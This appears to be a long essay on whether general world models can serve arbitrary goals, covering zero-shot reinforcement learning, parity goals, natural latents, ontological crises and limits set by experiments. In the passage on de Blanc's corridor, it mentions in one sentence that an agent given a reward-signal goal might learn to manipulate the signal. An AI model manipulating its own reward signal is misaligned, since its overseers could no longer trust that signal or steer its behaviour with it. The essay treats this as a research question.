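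A learned model may infer a variable from only one of the cues in its data, which matters for goals that take an agent into new conditions where that cue is missing. A robot that judges how slippery a floor is by its color may be unable to do so in the dark, although it could also have learned from its data to judge by the way its feet slide. Its model would appear to represent slipperiness in every test done in good light.

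Chance also affects whether a model learns a variable. Vakalis ran the same training twenty times, changing only the randomness, near the point where models were beginning to learn from the harder source. Nine of the twenty models passed the test for the variable. After a quarter as much training, none passed. Knowing a model's architecture and data is therefore not always enough to tell whether it has a variable, and someone may have to test the trained model.

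### When a goal does not fit the features

Zero-shot reinforcement learning shows what an agent may do when its model only partly covers a goal. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which the agent receives its reward function only after training, as in reward-free exploration, but must then act well at once, without further training or planning.

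One common method is called successor features. During training, the agent learns a set of features φ of each state and a good policy for each weighted sum of them. When a new reward r arrives, the agent finds the weighted sum closest to r and follows the policy for that sum. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, gives the weights as

z = (Cov φ)⁻¹ E[r φ],

where E is an average over the states in the training data and Cov φ is the average of φφᵀ. The agent then behaves as if its reward were zᵀφ. The remainder, r − zᵀφ, has no effect on what it does.

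Suppose someone wants a room to be warm and a hidden valve to be open, and cares somewhat more about the valve. The goal is r = 0.6w + 0.8v, where w is warmth and v is the valve. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated in the training data. The agent has a feature for warmth but none for the valve, so Cov φ is 1, E[r w] is 0.6, and the agent pursues 0.6w. The whole goal has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Warmth accounts for 36 percent of that variance, and the valve, which the agent ignores, accounts for the other 64 percent.

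The agent warms the room and leaves the valve to chance. If w and v can each be 1 or −1, an agent that controlled both could score at most 1.4, while this one averages 0.6. It can do worse if the quickest way to warm the room also shuts the valve and nobody discovered this while collecting the data. It would then score 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, slightly below the average of 0 it would get by leaving both to chance.

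The 36 percent is thus a poor guide to how well the agent will do. If warm rooms and open valves had had a correlation of 0.5 in the data, the same calculation would give 68 percent, but the agent would still only warm the room.

Ollivier proved that following the projected reward is the best policy on average if rewards are white noise, meaning that each state's reward is independent of every other's. Under that assumption, the part of the reward that the projection leaves out is as likely to favor a course of action as to count against it, so an agent that knows only z can do no better than ignore that part. This is a reasonable defense of the method for goals drawn at random, but it does little for a person who has one particular goal and knows that the valve matters. Ollivier also notes that any description of rewards with a fixed, finite number of features must treat some different rewards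 as the same. The agent in the example can't distinguish "warm" from "warm with the valve open".

The best features depend on the goals designers expect. Ollivier studied the extreme case of a single feature, in a world where the agent can go to any state and stay there. If rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states. The agent checks the reward at those two states, goes to the better one and never considers the rest of the world. If each goal is instead to reach a particular state, a single feature can be enough for all the goals, provided it gives each state a different number.

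*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that the same features are best for three quite different families of random goals, but only for agents that stay close to a reference policy. For agents that weight distant rewards nearly as much as immediate ones, these features capture the parts of a reward that vary slowly from one state to the next. They are presumably a poor fit for goals that depend on small differences between neighboring states.

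An agent can get around the projection by first forming a rough description of the reward and then choosing finer features based on it. Ollivier cites a proof that two such stages are enough to represent any reward. An agent that plans can instead calculate the reward of each outcome it predicts. But neither method helps if the agent's model contains no information about the valve.

### An agent smaller than its world

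A larger model could keep more variables, but the big world hypothesis is a reason to doubt that any model could be large enough to keep them all. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. This description comes from a summary by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, of a talk by the researcher Khurram Javed.

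Part of the argument doesn't depend on the size of today's computers. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, points out that an agent is part of the world it models. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent in full detail, so one part of the model would be as big as the whole agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this limit by treating the agent as a computation that runs inside its environment. It proves that such an agent, whatever its size, has finite capacity and can't produce some patterns of behavior.

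Lewandowski and colleagues also proved that an agent whose objective is what they call interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning. Interactivity rewards behavior that is complex but predictable from the agent's own past. They chose this objective to make continual learning necessary, so the proof doesn't show that every goal requires it. An agent whose only goal is to keep a room warm, for example, can probably stop learning at some point.

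A small agent can do well at a single goal. A University of Edinburgh lecture cites a theorem by Dong and colleagues showing that a learning agent of limited size falls short of the best unlimited one by an amount that depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. But that agent can use its reward to learn what it can safely forget.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that deep networks will keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality. But models trained on similar data with similar measures of error may also come to leave out the same variables.

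### Choosing what to represent

*A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) gives three reasons why an agent's description of the world omits most of it: the agent can't observe some details, can't process others, and has no purpose that the rest would serve. A general world model has no final goal to determine which details are relevant, so its designers have to use another standard. In next-token prediction, the standard is how much a variable reduces the loss. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, it is how much a feature helps with the random rewards the designers assumed. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of what to keep and what to discard as a central problem for agents that keep learning.

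In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose keeping whatever most expands an agent's future ability to model and plan. They call this representational empowerment, and formally define it as a measure of how many different future models an agent can reliably reach by editing its present one. In practice, they count an edit as valuable if it lets the agent achieve goals it couldn't achieve before.

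In a test of this idea, 70 people had to discover how the temperature, color and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step, they chose whether to observe the flasks in coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine observations distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose medium detail 43 percent of the time, fine 38 percent and coarse 19 percent, and they chose medium more often as they gained experience. Those who used medium detail more often also achieved somewhat more goals, although this was only a correlation. Representational empowerment predicted the choices of detail better than the alternatives, including the amount of information gained.

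This is good evidence that people don't try to represent everything they could. But as a standard for a general world model, it favors whatever serves many goals. When Dai and colleagues' system can't list every possible goal, it scores a new element on a sample of them, so a variable that matters only to a goal outside the sample gets no credit. The system also removes "narrowly task-specific" elements before it moves on to a new environment. This is sensible when memory is limited, but it means deliberately discarding goal-specific knowledge.

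*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises which variables it models for each new task. It aims to keep the variables that directly affect the current reward and those that affect these variables one step earlier. When a new task arrives, the agent probes its environment, for example by lifting cubes of different weights, to expose variables it may have missed. It then adjusts its existing model and adds room for new variables. In simulated movement and robot manipulation, this let it adapt to new tasks with relatively little data.

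### Adding the variable later

One objection to the argument above is that if a goal needs a variable the model lacks, the agent can add it with some targeted training. Feng and colleagues' results support this objection, and so does Vakalis's coefficient. Five models had not learned the coefficient, but the same architecture learned it from the same data once it was trained to predict it.

The reply works best when the agent still has its records and a signal for the missing variable. Rewards can sometimes provide that signal. In the valve example, suppose the agent receives the reward for each state it has recorded. It can calculate that warmth explains only 36 percent of the variation in reward, so it can tell that something is missing. Subtracting 0.6w from each reward leaves 0.8v, the target it needs to learn about the valve. Having only one target also limits the agent less than it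 limited a general model, because the agent now needs only the combination of variables its goal depends on. It may still need other variables to predict how that combination will change, just as predicting where a swing will be requires its speed as well as its position.

An agent that receives its goal only as a description has no such leftover to learn from, so someone has to measure the variable in enough cases to train on. Vakalis could supply the right answer for every episode because the environment was artificial and its coefficients were known. The run that memorized its training episodes shows that an agent can appear to have learned a variable when it hasn't, so any repair needs to be tested on new cases.

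The repair may not be quick, either. Vakalis trained the successful models for as many steps as the ones that had missed the coefficient, so the experiment doesn't show that briefly training a finished model further would have been enough. Jeen found that zero-shot agents trained first on a small, poor dataset and then on a better one did no better than agents trained from scratch on the better one. Letting the agents practice in the environment for 250,000 steps didn't reliably improve them. Jeen was trying to make up for poor data generally, not to add one known variable, so this is only indirect evidence against quick repairs, but it does suggest that starting from an existing model doesn't always help.

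Targeted training won't help if the records contain no information about the variable. If nothing the agent has recorded varies with the position of the valve, a stronger training signal can at most make it memorize which past states had the valve open. To find out whether the valve is open now, the agent has to install a sensor or open up the wall and look.

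## Goals about fine details, odd categories and things that theory redefines

For some goals, an agent can learn almost nothing useful from even very accurate measurements. Suppose an agent wants the number of sand grains on a beach to be even. Any model that includes sand and whole numbers can express this goal, but miscounting by a single grain gives the wrong answer.

### Counting sand

Suppose the agent counts N grains and has a probability e of miscounting each one, independently of the others, by missing it or counting it twice. It will be right about whether the total is even if it makes an even number of mistakes. To find the chance of that, write +1 for each grain it counts correctly and −1 for each miscount, and multiply them all together. The product is +1 if the number of mistakes is even and −1 if it is odd. Each grain contributes 1 − 2e on average, so N independent grains give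 an average product of (1 − 2e)^N. If p is the probability that the agent is right, the average product is also p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Therefore

p = ½(1 + (1 − 2e)^N).

With a million grains, which is less than a cupful, and an error rate of one in a million, p is only about 57 percent. The agent makes just one mistake on average, so its count is a very accurate measure of how much sand there is, but it is only slightly better than a coin toss for telling odd from even. To be right 99 percent of the time, the agent would need an error rate of about one in a hundred million. A very small beach might have a trillion grains and require an error rate of one in a hundred trillion for the same accuracy.

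Sampling doesn't help either. Surveying a hundred patches could give a good estimate of the total, but it would give no information about whether the total is even.

The rule is simple once somebody states it, because the agent only has to switch between "odd" and "even" each time it counts a grain. It is much harder to learn from examples if only some of the grains matter and the agent doesn't know which. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), a progress report on research into how minds form abstractions, used a problem of this kind to illustrate the limits of gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Getting part of the answer right brings no improvement, so the number of training steps grows exponentially with the size of the solution.

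### Control in place of knowledge

The agent wants the number of grains to be even, and it can achieve this without knowing the current number by clearing the beach and counting the grains it puts back. If the grains pass through a machine one at a time, the agent can check each grain three times and accept the majority verdict. If the checks are independent and each is wrong one time in a million, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion, and the agent gets the parity of a million grains right about 99.9997 percent of the time. It could also put back just two grains. In either case, it has to remove every grain of the old sand first and then keep out any sand that the wind and waves bring in.

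This is a good reply to anyone who offers the sand goal as a counterexample. The agent makes a new fact that it already knows, instead of learning the one it seemed to need. It does this with sieves, walls and counting machines, which any good general world model would cover. This takes a great deal of work and ruins the beach, but it requires very little goal-specific learning.

Control can work even where prediction is physically impossible. *The Plan* describes molecules bouncing around in a box. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time the only information that still helps a person or even a superintelligence predict the gas is its total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. An agent that wants an even number of molecules in the left half of the box at noon therefore can't ensure this by measuring the gas that morning. But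 it could freeze the gas onto the right-hand wall, which would leave zero molecules, an even number, in the left half.

Arbital's hash goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. Neither measurement nor control helps with this goal. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 512 bits. Changing one bit of the data changes the string in a way nobody knows how to predict without running the function. If the strings behave like random ones, a given state of the universe has about one chance in 10¹⁵⁴ of producing zero.

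To calculate the hash, an agent would need a complete record of the universe, including the record itself. To control the hash, it would have to put the whole universe, including itself, into one exact state. In the sand example, the agent could be sure of the result by replacing a complicated state with a simple one, such as two grains, but nobody knows a simple state whose hash is zero. Every available action seems to have the same tiny chance of success, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

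Nobody has proved that SHA-512 is this hard to steer, and AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the full cipher. But even a complete break of SHA-512 would help only an agent that could choose the data to be hashed, and no part of the universe can set the whole universe's state.

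The hash goal does not refute strong orthogonality, because an agent paid to pursue it would do no better. It isn't a counterexample to the claim about general world models either, since no agent can pursue it competently.

### Categories that another model may lack

A goal can also be strange because of the categories it uses. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue if nobody does. An agent whose model includes colors and dates can easily make things grue by painting green whatever people will examine before the date and painting everything else blue. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", could define "green" in terms of those words and the date, and might think that green was the odd category. This makes it hard to call a goal's concepts strange without taking some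 vocabulary for granted.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for a test that does not depend on vocabulary. They imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. They asked when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. Their answer uses two conditions:

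- *Mediation.* Once an agent knows the latent variable, X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is the standard example. Any sizable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion provide no further information about the molecules in another.

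Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. For the "if" part, Bob's variable must carry everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's variable determines it too. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. The guarantee therefore requires that Bob be able to calculate Alice's variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

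The result also holds approximately. In an earlier version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell considered two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. But it shows practically nothing about whether the number of heads in the first batch was even, so almost a full bit of uncertainty remains.

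Whether a beach has an even number of grains fails the redundancy condition in the same way, because neither half of the beach reveals it. Bob could explain everything the two halves have in common using the depth of the sand and the typical grain size, without any variable that reveals the parity. The earlier version of the paper required only that no single observation be indispensable. Parity fails this weaker condition too, because leaving one grain uncounted makes it unknown.

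"Grue", however, passes the redundancy test. Suppose two photographs show different parts of an emerald, and each is labeled with the date when someone first examined the stone. Either photograph is enough to tell whether the emerald is grue. By the first half of the proof, anyone whose latent variables explain what the photographs have in common can also tell. So redundancy distinguishes information that many parts of the world repeat from information that is lost if any part is missing, but it doesn't distinguish odd words from ordinary ones. *The Plan* concedes that natural latents are much less informative about how a mind should represent information than about which information it needs.

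A general world model can therefore probably express a goal whose terms satisfy redundancy, however peculiar the goal sounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a goal whose terms fail the condition, and such a goal may require goal-specific knowledge. It may still be attainable, since Bob might happen to track the right variable, and any agent that can see every grain can count them. The theorem also assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions. Agents with limited memory often won't, such as those that miss variables that account for a third of a percent of their prediction error.

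### Whether different minds settle on the same categories

Wentworth also proposed that a wide variety of minds will come to use the same categories because of how the world is, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. If this is right, an agent with a good general world model should already have most of the concepts that anyone's goals refer to.

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that the similarity of minds is almost the only reason they share categories. Harwood imagines two systems that play a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. Both see the same grid, can flip the same pixels and are limited to equally short programs. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. The first would probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom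 half", and the second "rim" and "middle", although only their goals differ.

The game shows how a goal can determine which categories an agent forms. But its pixels start in a random arrangement, so no region has anything in common with any other. That leaves nothing for a natural latent to capture, and categories can come only from goals. Either system could easily learn the other's categories, since it sees every pixel. A commenter added that if both systems played on the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict what the other would do. An odd goal can thus make a category useful to agents that don't share the goal.

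Harwood also mentions honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. People can understand these dances only because some of them set out to and spent years studying them. A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that convergence is a prediction about highly capable, general-purpose agents, and that narrower ones may use only some of the natural categories. The defender argued that even an agent that cared about the exact positions of individual atoms would use natural categories to get things done, because doing without them could take exponentially more computation or data. This is plausible for the means an agent uses, but it doesn't imply that the agent's model already contains what it needs to recognize success. An agent that cares about the positions of atoms still has to find out where they are.

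Kulveit took a middle position in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast through water, but both also have backbones. Squid have no backbone and look quite different. Kulveit expects minds that learn from similar environments under similar pressures to converge in the same way, but expects the agreement to be fragile when those conditions change. Image classifiers label ordinary pictures of apples correctly, but a change that people see as faint noise can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For example, the attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow.

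This matters more for pursuing a goal than for describing one. An agent that identifies apples in every photograph just as we do could still produce something unrecognizable if it tried to make the most apple-like thing possible. So an agent whose category is good enough for prediction may still need to learn more before it can safely maximize that category.

### What neural networks have in common

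As evidence that categories converge, Wentworth and Lorell cited research on neural networks, including the study that proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. The usual test gives pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then measures how similarly the two models arrange the items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the scores go up as networks get bigger, even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks look more similar by chance. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among them.

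To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its resemblance to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall similarity. It stayed near 0.85 on a measure that compares only the ten nearest neighbors of each item. More capable language models were closer to vision models in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), EPFL's own account of the work, Brbić says that what matters is "who is near whom".

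Even this agreement may cover only broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used the same neighbor measure with larger collections. A vision model and a language model agreed on 13.5 percent of the ten nearest neighbors in a collection of 1,024 items, but on only 0.8 percent in a collection of 15 million. For a captioned photograph of a car, the vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while the language model picks captions about the same make.

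Researchers still disagree about what these results mean. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for picking the best layers can remove a real trend, so the networks may still be converging overall. They also point out that the ten nearest neighbors in a bigger collection are closer to the original item, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from a stricter test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks converge on relations between items at both small and large scales, but much less on exact distances.

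However, the stricter test is the relevant one for goals about fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between models of the same type, such as two vision models, held steady as the collection grew. This supports Harwood's point that minds with different senses may divide up the world differently. The broad agreement could also have a human source. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that the networks are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. If so, their categories would suit most goals that people have but might suit other goals poorly.

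### A corridor with an extra place

An agent can also start with the categories its goal needs and then lose them as it learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. If an agent's goal refers to things in one ontology and the agent adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

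In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Its goal was defined as a value for each of the four old places, so none of the five new ones has a value.

De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new place to an old one, or to several with some probability, and a second map in the other direction. A computer adjusts both maps until each model, when translated, matches the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new place into the old model, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should end up where the new model predicts. Both models should also predict the same sights. The value of a new place is then the average value of the old places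 it maps to.

The best of ten runs matched each new end with the corresponding old end and split the new middle place almost equally between two old places. The right end kept its value of 1, and every other place had a value of 0, as common sense suggests. But the same map would have given a less obvious answer if the agent's goal had been to stand in the third place from the left.

| New place, from the left | Old place it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
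|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The third place from the left was next to the right end in the old corridor, but it isn't in the new one. The map gives more weight to the place next to the right end, so an agent that had wanted to be third from the left would stand fourth from the left. Although it would then know everything about the corridor, nothing it could observe there would show whether this was a mistake.

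De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Giving the agent a goal about its own sensations, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, because its sensations stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory, since people build agents to change the world and an agent might learn to manipulate the signal instead.

### Making diamonds after physics changes

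Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the same difficulty for a goal that seems precise. A diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which it measures by counting carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so a lack of it can't explain the agent's failures.

Suppose an agent's designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They build the agent so that it can only consider universes in which atoms are the most basic things, and they program it to count the diamonds in each one. The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. Because it can't conclude that atoms have parts, its simplest available explanation is that it is watching the output of an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum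 physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and its actions would be hard to predict.

An agent that can consider other kinds of universe avoids this mistake, but it needs a rule for recognizing carbon in its new model. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and reports no known general formula that solves it. The agent could run into the problem long before it made any discovery in physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

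A commenter on the article objected that the problem comes from the artificial example. The commenter argued that writing a definition of diamond directly into an agent's model is an obvious dead end, and that a sensible agent would learn what the word refers to. The process that taught it the meaning under the old physics could teach it again under the new one. This is a strong objection to the idea that every change of theory leaves an agent helpless, since people went on buying diamonds without difficulty after physicists discovered the nucleus.

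### Missing knowledge or a missing decision

Some of what the agent lacks in these cases is ordinary knowledge. It has to find the new theory and then identify the old things in the new model. Natural latents help explain why the second step often succeeds. De Blanc mentions an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and which replaces its classical physics with quantum physics. A gas's temperature can be worked out from any sizable portion of it. If the new theory agrees with the old one's predictions about those portions and explains what they have in common, it must contain enough information to work out the temperature. The goal therefore still applies, and the agent doesn't have to decide anything.

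But the guarantee covers only the observations that both theories predict in the same way. Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons and forms the same chemical bonds. It then has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. It may know the crystal's exact mass, half-life and chemistry and still have no answer, because its original goal was defined without that distinction. Relearning the word "diamond" from examples would not help if none of them were carbon-14. Even a goal about phlogiston could be kept by stipulating that a lack of oxygen counts as phlogiston, since burning actually takes up oxygen, but nothing in chemistry makes that choice necessary.

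In these cases, the agent still needs a decision about what the goal meant. It could ask its programmers, who may have a view about carbon-14 even if they had never thought about it. Arbital points out that the problem can then recur, because an agent whose instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms may no longer know whom to ask.

Making a decision, unlike filling a gap in knowledge, requires no further data. An agent that rules that carbon-14 counts can make diamonds as competently as any agent paid to follow the same ruling. An ontological crisis is therefore weak evidence that some goals are hard to pursue, and much better evidence that a goal may not determine what an agent will do. Two agents could start with the same goal, learn the same physics and end up making different crystals. De Blanc suggested that, before switching the agent on, designers could translate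 its goal into every ontology it might adopt. They would then make the decisions themselves, but only for the theories they had thought of.

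## Goals that need experiments no one has run

An agent can know exactly what its goal means and still be unable to choose between two plans because no existing observation shows which would work. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Two hypotheses fit all the existing data equally well but make different predictions about something nobody has checked. If the choice of plan depends on which hypothesis is true, the agent needs a new observation to tell them apart, and it may have to run an experiment to get one.

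Suppose an agent has learned about gravity only by watching apples fall in one room. Two hypotheses could fit what it has seen. One is that everything everywhere accelerates downward at the same constant rate. The other is that the apples and the Earth attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them. The second hypothesis implies that an apple's acceleration rises by about three parts in ten million as it falls one meter, far too little for an ordinary camera to detect. The agent can use either hypothesis to catch apples, but to put one into orbit it has to know which is right, since nothing could orbit if everything simply accelerated downward.

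Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why further thought about the same data wouldn't help. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds stay the same as before the agent saw the data. An agent that started with even odds will pick the right plan half the time, however long it thinks.

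An agent may not have worked out everything its hypotheses predict, though, and then the data it already has could be enough to choose between them. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, but nobody had a satisfactory explanation until Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. An agent can also favor the simpler hypothesis from the start. This is usually sensible, but someone who had seen only falling apples would probably choose constant acceleration because it is simpler, and be wrong.

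### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that a good enough reasoner needs very little data comes from a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 receive pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars at one bit per second. Each picture contains about four million bits, and they have ten years to study each of the early ones before the next arrives. They work out much of the other universe's physics and eventually outwit the senders. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he saw. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

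Yudkowsky's limit on learning allows a lot to be learned from little data. One bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so a million well-chosen bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from 2 to the power of a million. One reader who defended the claim guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain megabytes. But Yudkowsky also stated that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation, so even a large amount of data can be useless for a particular goal.

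A computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed rebuttal, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal accepts that the first few images rule out a huge number of possible worlds. An agent could probably work out that objects exist, that they move and that space has three dimensions. Further images quickly become less informative. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimeters over three frames. Three positions are just enough to estimate one acceleration, but not to test whether it is constant. Later frames can test that, but after the first 2,000, one more adds hardly anything.

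The video also doesn't show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move a little over a nanometer in ten seconds, nearly a million times less than the width one pixel might cover. (titotal gives a smaller distance because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A light breeze would move them far more. To measure the attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

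Simplicity doesn't help the agent here either. To explain the falling apple by universal attraction, it would have to assume that an object some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple lies out of view. An accelerating spaceship carrying the camera would be a simpler explanation. This is close to the thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity, so an agent that took it seriously might well invent the theory, but would have no reason to believe it. And titotal's own example pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravitation nor general relativity.

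Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they appear to. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, while titotal argued that it could not assign high probabilities to the right laws. Some readers replied that general relativity might look about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics. Even then, the superintelligence would only have both theories as candidates, which is enough to design an experiment that distinguishes them but not to rely on a plan that works under only one.

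The story contains a good example of underdetermination. The best minds on Earth study the first picture for ten years and are still left with two theories. One is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid that changes step by step according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out all the leading versions of the automaton theory. Later, the characters learn a great deal by reading the senders' scientific papers, and they persuade someone in the other universe to mix vials for them. They need far fewer observations than the senders did, but they still need experiments.

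*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* cites real machines in support of Yudkowsky's view. A machine built at Cornell recovered laws of motion from measurements of simple mechanical systems, and a robot called Adam studied yeast genetics. Both are impressive examples of learning from limited data, but the Cornell researchers had chosen systems that displayed the laws clearly, and Adam ran its own experiments.

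### A floor under the time a project takes

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He listed five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

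The speed of the outside world sets a minimum time for many projects. Suppose a project takes 20 years of thought and 10 years of experiments that must run one after another. An AI that thinks ten times faster would cut the total from 30 years to 12. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would do the thinking in about a week, but the project would still take just over 10 years, which is only about three times faster than the original 30.

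In general, if a project needs T years of thought and E years of sequential experiments, and thinking becomes s times faster, the project becomes

(T + E) / (T/s + E)

times faster. However large s is, this can't exceed (T + E)/E. Computer scientists call the same result Amdahl's law when they calculate how much a faster part can speed up a whole program.

The formula assumes that the AI runs the same experiments as before, with less thinking time between them. A better reasoner might see that half of them are unnecessary, and the project would then take about 5 years, a sixfold gain. Once thinking takes hardly any time, an agent gains much more by choosing experiments well than by thinking still faster.

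Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By the formula, a tenfold speedup is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most a tenth of the original time. The prediction therefore depends on AI shortening the experiments as well, and Amodei expects AI to find ways around the other limits over time. But Amodei was very skeptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, which would require unavoidable waiting to make up at most one percent of the original time.

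People have criticized this forecast from both directions, and the dispute is mainly about how much of E is fixed. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty objects that Amodei mostly passes over the general tools that would make laboratory work faster, and argues that AI can't reach its full potential in biology without much better data. Others think Amodei is too cautious, because AI could put far more thought into speeding up experiments than our whole civilization ever has.

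### Running experiments side by side, in simulation or on a smaller scale

Experiments must run in sequence only when the design of one depends on the result of another, and a different design can sometimes remove that dependence. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals has a certain effect, and a test takes a month but can be done on a mixture. An agent could test half the chemicals, then half of whichever group contains the right one, and so on for ten months. Or it could number the chemicals from 0 to 1,023 in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, each containing all the chemicals that have a 1 in that place. It could then run all ten tests at the same time and identify the chemical after one month, because each test shows whether one digit of its number is 1 or 0.

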